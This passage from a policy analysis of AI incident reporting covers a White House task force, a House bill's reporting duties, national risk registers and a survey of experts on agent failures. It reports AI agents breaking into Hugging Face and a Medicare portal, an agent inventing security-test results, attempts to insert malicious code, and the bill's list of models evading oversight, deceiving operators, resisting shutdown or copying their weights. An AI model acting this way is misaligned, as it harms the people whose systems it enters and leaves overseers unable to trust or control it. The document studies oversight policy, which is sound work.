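The legal force of the order is doubtful. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, but Aydogan notes that its statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalties. A White House task force normally can't impose a duty on private companies unless a law gives it the power, and no federal statute clearly requires these reports. The administration can apply pressure in other ways, since AI companies sell to the government and want its goodwill. Even so, Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November, more than seven weeks after the demand, that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

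On 15 October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter. According to Hoefer, the task force used its first formal meeting to put Emil Michael in charge of designing a way for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Michael is the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, so his main job is military technology.

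Hoefer describes the task force's interest as broad, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, whereas the key practices focus on agents that cross a limit on their own. The two channels could work well together, but they could also make the count less accurate. If a developer reports the same escape to Michael's office and to CISA under different names, an analyst may count it twice. If Michael's form has a single category for all incidents, somebody will have to separate the accidents from the attacks later, perhaps without the logs.

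Companies also have a reason to withhold information. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The task force seems to have recognised this. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That would do little to protect them from private lawsuits, which regulators don't control.

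### A bill with deadlines and penalties

Congress could supply the missing legal force. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in June, before the summer's break-ins. His office complained in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Two California Democrats became cosponsors in August, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which still listed the bill as "introduced" late that month.

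The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to decide which models and developers the law covers. A covered developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity had occurred, and sooner if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It would also have to send supplemental reports as it learned more. The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders about urgent reports within 48 hours and about supplemental reports within 30 days.

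Much of the reportable activity needs no attacker and no harm. The first item covers behaviour showing that a model is attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access. Others cover a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, and dangerous capabilities in hacking or weapons. Evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research also counts if the developer believes it could have serious implications for national security or public safety. (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes an October proposal from the advocacy group ARI that would go further on this last subject, by making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.)

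Each report must name any known or suspected "threat actor", but only "as applicable", so a developer could leave that line blank.

The bill exempts laboratories from reporting behaviour that comes solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, as long as the model isn't in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate that it would do the same if it were. OpenAI's July test was meant to elicit hacking of assigned targets, which didn't include Hugging Face, so the attack on the company would probably still be reportable. The exemption wouldn't cover the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because it was researching medical spending rather than being evaluated.

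The Medicare case also shows how large the penalties could be. The maximum is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate offence. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so under the bill a report would have been due by 19 August. If OpenAI had waited to tell the Commerce Department until 10 September, the day it emailed Services Australia, the report would have been 22 days late and the maximum penalty would have been $44 million. The Secretary would have to consider good faith and other mitigating factors, so the actual penalty would probably be far lower.

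The bill would require a developer to report a serious near-miss only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, such as a third party's action or luck. This would limit the number of reports and pick out the events that should worry officials most. It would also hide how often safeguards alone prevented an accident, although many attempts by agents would still be reportable under the first item.

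In return, courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or punish it for anything except breaking the reporting law. Officials could still act on a report to prevent a danger, and a plaintiff could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. These protections answer most of Hoefer's worry about candour, but a regulator might reasonably object to learning about a dangerous practice from a report it couldn't use to regulate that practice.

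Despite its broad list, the bill leaves out accidents in which the model shows nothing close to intent. Its definition no longer requires an attacker, but "evade", "deceive" and "resist" describe a system that is working against somebody. An agent that misreads a stock figure and sets off a chain of cancelled hospital deliveries does none of these things, so its developer would have nothing to report, even if patients died, unless the Secretary added such accidents by regulation.

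Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is closer to California's law. It lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident but, unlike California's law, doesn't require that anyone die or be injured.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition of an incident that doesn't depend on intent. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the system is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If the developer had claimed that its agents couldn't reach the internet from a test environment, it would be an incident if an agent did, whatever the agent was trying to do. A misread stock figure could also count if the developer had made a claim about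 accuracy. A developer that claims little would have few incidents, so officials would have to insist on thorough claims.

### Victims and threat analysts

The October practices offer less to people harmed by an AI agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. That is a little harsh, since one practice is to coordinate with affected parties, and the agencies also advise developers to open a channel for outside reports. But a company that finds an intruder in its systems doesn't know whose agent it is, or whether it is an agent at all, so it can't tell which developer's channel to use.

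Reporting a failure also does not fix it. In May, the forum warned officials in its slides not to assume that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability". The 2025 Action Plan had started from failures in critical services and called for response teams ready to deal with them. The key practices deal mainly with training and testing, and the agencies add only that they "may also apply" to organisations that use agents. A hospital whose own agent shuts down its computers is much closer to what the plan described, but it has gained less from the events of October than the AI laboratories have.

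Threat analysts haven't gained a clear source of data either. No public rule appears to require incident reports to be sent to the people who write the annual threat assessment. NSA is the closest thing to a route, because it belongs to the intelligence community and is one of the agencies that would receive reports. But the NSA centre that contributed to the practices works on the security of AI systems, and it has no published instruction to pass totals to the people who write the assessment. Clayton could give that instruction, since he runs both the intelligence community and the task force that wants the reports.

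Under Moran's bill, the Secretary of Commerce "may share" reports with intelligence agencies where appropriate, but must notify the chairs of the House and Senate intelligence committees of urgent reports and supplemental ones. If the bill passed, the chairs wouldn't have a full count of the AI failures developers reported, but they would hear about the most pressing ones and could ask the Director of National Intelligence why his assessment didn't mention them.

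## Assessments that include accidents, and whether to copy them

A Director of National Intelligence who wanted to add AI accidents to his assessment could use an existing method. British officials score accidents and attacks on the same grid, and American officials compared the two in 2011. In 2025 an Australian charity used the British method to survey experts about AI risks, including failures with no attacker.

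### How the British register scores a risk

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Its companion booklet, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains the scoring.

Officials start by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. Officials could score a week-long outage of the AI agents that maintain hospital computers, caused by a faulty update, but "AI failure" would be too vague to score.

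They then estimate how likely the scenario is and put it in one of five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, or above 25. They score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) across seven kinds of effect, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the results. Each risk ends up in one cell of a five-by-five grid.

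The web version of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* describes risks as either malicious threats or non-malicious events, "such as accidents or natural hazards".

Intent does affect the period that the likelihood covers. Officials look five years ahead for non-malicious risks but only two years ahead for malicious ones, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. As a result, two risks that are equally likely in any one year can get different scores. Suppose a breakdown at a power station and a cyberattack on it each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. The chance of a breakdown within five years is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6 per cent, which puts it in the second-highest band. The chance of an attack within two years is 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or 4 per cent, which is a band lower. Comparing the two requires converting them to the same period.

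AI agents fit the two-year period better, even when nobody means any harm, because developers may replace their models every few months.

### Where AI appears in the register

The 2026 edition came out on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The UK Government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. It therefore covers AI in its separate *Chronic risks analysis*, which includes 26 such risks and uses a different method.

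Classing AI as a chronic risk suits a slow change such as the loss of jobs to software, but not what the government calls an "acute" risk, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers in an afternoon. However, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause it or make it worse. An AI failure could come under a new entry called "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, caused by a faulty software update and not by an attacker. But the guide's own example of AI's effect on the register is that it makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and an official following that example would think about attackers.

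The new entry is also a useful precedent for scoring AI accidents, even if they are highly uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Officials put the risk on the register even though that range covers nine of the grid's 25 cells.

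In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, did not promise that it would, but pointed to the science department's AI risk register, which does include them. Britain therefore has a civilian assessment of AI failures as well as a national register, but the worst failures are in the civilian one.

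### The American assessment of 2011

The United States has compared accidents with attacks before. DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) describes 23 kinds of national-level event, of which nine are natural, four accidental and ten hostile. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence took part in the assessment. An unclassified account of the findings, also called *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, describes comparing hostile threats with natural and accidental hazards as "a central goal, and accomplishment".

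Officials gave low, high and best estimates of how many times a year each event would happen and what effects it would have. They kept six kinds of harm separate, including deaths, direct economic costs and psychological distress. To avoid false precision, they compared events only to within a factor of about ten. They could have assessed an AI accident with a short record in the same way without much difficulty.

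No such accident was on the list, however. The four accidental events were contaminated food, a chemical spill, a dam failure and a release of radiation from a reactor. Both computer events were attacks. A cyberattack that destroyed data counted if it cost at least $1 billion, but a software fault that did the same damage had no entry. An assessment can therefore have an accident category and still omit digital accidents if nobody thinks of them. DHS did name failures of the electric grid and the transport system as candidates for later editions.

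The department also admitted that estimates based on past events might miss rare, severe incidents, and that this was "particularly true" of accidents. Most of the results are classified.

### Sixty-four experts on five AI threats

Australia has no national risk assessment. Good Ancestors, a charity that wants Australia to regulate advanced AI, produced a partial substitute in August 2025. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), written by the same team, explains that the study applied the British method to five AI threats. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025) says the study's 64 experts came from universities, law firms, AI laboratories and elsewhere.

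Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) gives the definitions and scores. Three of the five threats need no attacker:

- **Unreliable agent actions:** an agent pursues the goal it was given but does so incompetently. For example, it reports that it has tested a system's security when it has invented the results.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently pursues a goal that nobody gave it, or exceeds its authority.
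- **Loss of control:** an AI system escapes human control, for instance by copying itself.

The other two are forms of misuse. In one, people strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the other, AI gives people dangerous capabilities, such as the knowledge to build a biological weapon.

The charity illustrated unauthorised actions with an imagined agent that breaks into confidential databases to gather market research. Ten months later, OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal while researching medical spending.

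The experts judged whether existing government measures were adequate, how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. Moderate harm starts at nine deaths or 20 million Australian dollars. "Significant" harm starts at 41 deaths or $200 million, "severe" at 201 deaths or $2 billion, and "catastrophic" at more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion. The table gives the share of experts who chose each answer. "Likely" means a chance of at least 55 per cent, and "high impact" means significant harm or worse.

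| Threat | Measures inadequate | Moderate harm likely | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

More experts expected moderate harm from unreliable agents than from either form of misuse. Fifty-four per cent answered "catastrophic" for loss of control, more than for any other threat. An assessment limited to hostile actors would leave out both unreliable agents and loss of control.

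The figures are opinions, though, and the survey was small. Even if the 64 were a random sample of experts, the margin of error on the 71 per cent would be about 11 percentage points. The gap between 52 and 47 per cent could easily be chance, but the gap between 71 and 33 per cent probably isn't. People who agree to answer a safety charity's questions may also worry about AI more than their colleagues do. And the $20 million threshold is low for a whole country over five years, since one bad failure at a large company could reach it.

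The Strategist article compares loss of control with a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. It puts the likelihood of loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, similar to the 5 to 25 per cent that the British register gives a catastrophic pandemic. But the British figure is the chance of the catastrophe itself, while the Australian figure is the chance of moderate harm or worse. The experts rated severity separately, so it doesn't follow that they saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

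The method can still distinguish dangers that have the same expected loss, as separate failures and a shared fault did in the invented hospital example. If the 200 agents fail separately, the chance of at least one uncontained failure within five years is 1 − 0.9995<sup>1000</sup>, or 39 per cent, and a failure would cost $100 million. If the costs are in Australian dollars, that is very likely by British standards but only moderate in cost. The shared fault has a chance of about 0.5 per cent over the same period and would cost about $10 billion, which is severe. An official looking at the grid would see two dangers that call for different preparations.

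### American agencies and their missing likelihoods

The closest recent American attempt covered critical infrastructure. In December 2023, CISA divided AI risks into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and "failures in AI design and implementation", which cause malfunctions or unintended behaviour. IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes how Homeland Security kept these categories in its April 2024 guidelines. Dark Reading's *Feds* reports that the Department of Energy's own list included "unintentional failure modes". Both departments separated accidents from misuse, but NIST's draft categories of May 2026 did not.

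An executive order of October 2023 required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess its AI risks every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the first 17 assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that all of them identified how the sector used AI, and 16 fully set out ways to reduce the risks. Only one estimated how likely any of the risks was. None combined likelihood with impact to give a level of risk, so the agencies couldn't show which precautions mattered most.

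The agencies hadn't scored the likelihood of either accidents or attacks, so this wasn't a bias against accidents. They had 90 days, the Homeland Security template didn't include likelihoods, and CISA officials said there was little past data to work from.

GAO's own definitions come from computer security, and an agency that followed them to the letter could complete every part of an assessment and still miss an AI accident. GAO defines a threat broadly enough to include an accident, but defines likelihood as the probability that a threat can exploit a vulnerability. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose isn't exploiting a vulnerability. GAO defines impact as harm from the loss, disclosure or alteration of information, or from a system being unavailable. The patient could die without any of these happening.

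GAO recommended that Homeland Security fix its guidance quickly. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and the department expected to finish in March 2027. It attributed the delay to a wider review of infrastructure policy under Executive Order 14239, which also called for an American risk register. President Trump had meanwhile revoked the 2023 order that required the yearly assessments.

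### What near-misses add

Serious accidents are rare, so officials who count only accidents have little data. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near-misses. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's May workshop, recommends aviation as a model for AI. Aviation reports cover everything from loading to disembarkation, and people can file them confidentially, with identifying details removed. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers send these reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish anyone for a mistake.

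With only one serious failure on record for the hospital agents, the top of the confidence interval was more than 200 times the bottom. If the hospitals had also logged 30 near-misses over the same period, the interval for near-misses would be about 20 to 43, with the top only about twice the bottom. Analysts could then notice within a year or two that a new model had doubled the rate of near-misses, but they might need decades to notice the same change in serious failures.

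Assessors would still have to work out how many near-misses turn into accidents, and the proportion may change with each model. Voluntary reports also can't supply a rate, because nobody knows how many people didn't report. Turri proposes a mandatory federal repository, which could provide the numbers, and a de-identified channel for engineers and whistleblowers, where the engineers could explain them.

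Two features of aviation don't carry over well to AI. A pilot usually notices a near-collision, whereas Anthropic took more than two months to notice that its model had sent the police a false tip. And there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so removing the company's name from a report about an agent that broke into a well-known website would do little to hide which company it was.

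Reports of near-misses don't replace investigations either. In 2021, more than 70 experts met online to discuss a body for computer incidents modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* presents their findings, which divide the work into discovering incidents, investigating them, and sharing the results. In the Medicare case, each step went wrong at a different organisation or a different time, so a single fix wouldn't have been enough.

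### Three places to put the subject

An official who wants to include AI accidents could put them in the annual threat assessment, in a separate report, or in a register that also covers attacks.

| Design | Who writes it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident chapter in the annual threat assessment | Intelligence agencies | The president and Congress already use it | The authors have little domestic data |
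| Separate hazard assessment | A civilian agency, such as NIST | Easier contact with developers | Nobody has to compare the results with attacks |
| Joint register | Both | One scale for accidents and attacks | Slow to agree, and secrecy can spread |

The Australian study's companion article in The Strategist argues for giving the subject to the national security community. It says existing regulators can handle AI in medical devices or aircraft, but nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI, and security agencies are used to judging unlikely events with catastrophic consequences. That is a good argument for involving those agencies, but a less convincing one for putting them in sole charge, because the most likely threat in the study's own survey was simple unreliability, and security agencies have no special experience of that.

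A civilian agency working alone would have the opposite weakness. It could count agents that strayed, but it might never see the intelligence showing that a foreign service had steered one of them. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that with very powerful AI, threats and vulnerabilities may become hard to tell apart, since weak oversight could produce a system that is itself a threat. If two offices kept separate lists, each could leave such a system off its own list because it expected the other to include it.

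The main reason to prefer a joint register is that investigators can record an unexplained intrusion before they know whether it was an attack or an accident. The civilian agency would supply figures on domestic accidents, and the intelligence agencies would add attacks and foreign accidents. The annual threat assessment could then include a short summary of the register.

### Objections to including accidents

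Intelligence officers may worry that a report on enemies could lose its force if it also had to cover faulty software. This objection is weak for the annual assessment, which already covers disease and icebreakers and would need only a paragraph for a judgement on AI failures. It is stronger for a register. The British register has 95 entries, and the guide highlights six, none of which is a digital failure. Scores help readers find the worst dangers, but an AI accident included within a broader entry would still be easy to overlook.

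Secrecy made the 2011 assessment much less useful to the public. Once officials compare an accident with a secret estimate of a terrorist attack, the comparison may become secret too, so a hospital that needs it can't read it. The British government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of its public register and publishes the rest. An American register could do the same, although officials might also have to withhold trade secrets and details of unfixed flaws.

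Civil libertarians have reason to fear surveillance of American companies. If the Director of National Intelligence had to estimate how often AI agents fail, the intelligence agencies would have a new reason to want developers' logs. A joint register would avoid most of this risk, because the civilian agency could collect the reports and pass on totals without the logs. There are so few developers that a total might still identify a company, so the law should also limit how the intelligence agencies may use the totals.

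**Technical skill** is scarce on both sides. Expertise in the Chinese navy is not much help in estimating how often a coding agent will cheat, but the infrastructure agencies didn't manage to estimate likelihoods either. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies acquire the expertise and tools to check developers' claims without relying entirely on the companies. Britain has put much of this expertise in its AI Security Institute. Narayan (2026) told parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute works with both the national security community and AI companies. One technical staff can therefore serve both sides, so each doesn't have to compete with the AI companies to hire its own.

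The hardest objection to answer is that reports may not be candid, since an honest one can help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Reporting to an intelligence agency could make this worse, because Executive Order 12333 requires the agency's head to report possible violations of certain federal laws to the Attorney General. Aviation's solution is to send reports to a body that can't punish anyone. Congress could give a civilian agency the same role and keep the reports out of court, much as the Moran bill would.

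Confidentiality has drawbacks, however. Services Australia could not have investigated a break-in that OpenAI had described only in an anonymous report to somebody else. The protection should therefore cover what a developer tells the register, but not remove any duty to warn the victim. Some developers would still say as little as possible, and a regulator would still have to find its own evidence. Those limits seem acceptable in exchange for data that officials otherwise wouldn't have.

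### A model clause

Section 617, the law behind the annual threat assessment, already leaves room for accidents but doesn't require them. Congress could add this:

> The assessment shall cover events in which an artificial intelligence system causes, or could foreseeably have caused, serious harm to the United States through error or uninstructed action, even if no person intended the harm. For each kind of event, it shall estimate the likelihood and impact, and state the number of known events and the amount of AI use in which they occurred. The Secretary of Commerce shall supply the domestic figures. Nothing in this section authorizes an intelligence agency to collect information about United States persons.

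The word "error" covers the misread stock figure, which "uninstructed action" alone probably wouldn't. The Secretary of Commerce appears because NIST is part of his department.

An event that harmed nobody is a good test for an assessment that includes accidents. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 cyber tests from 25 to 28 July 2026, using agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions and found no resulting real-world harm.

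The first sentence of the clause would require considering whether any of these actions could have done serious harm to the United States. An agent in the institute's tests had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and Americans use such software too. The case would qualify if the project was widely used, but probably not if it was a hobbyist's program with a dozen users.

The second sentence would require them to give numbers. There was no harm in 122 runs, so assuming the runs were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of harm is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/122</sup>, or about 2.4 per cent per run. They would also have to say that the institute had reduced the safeguards, so the figure might not apply to agents in ordinary use. They could get all of this from the institute's published results, without needing an American company's logs.

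The project's maintainer refused the code, but a more trusting one might have accepted it. An official who wanted to leave the case out could still argue that the refusal meant the harm wasn't "foreseeable".
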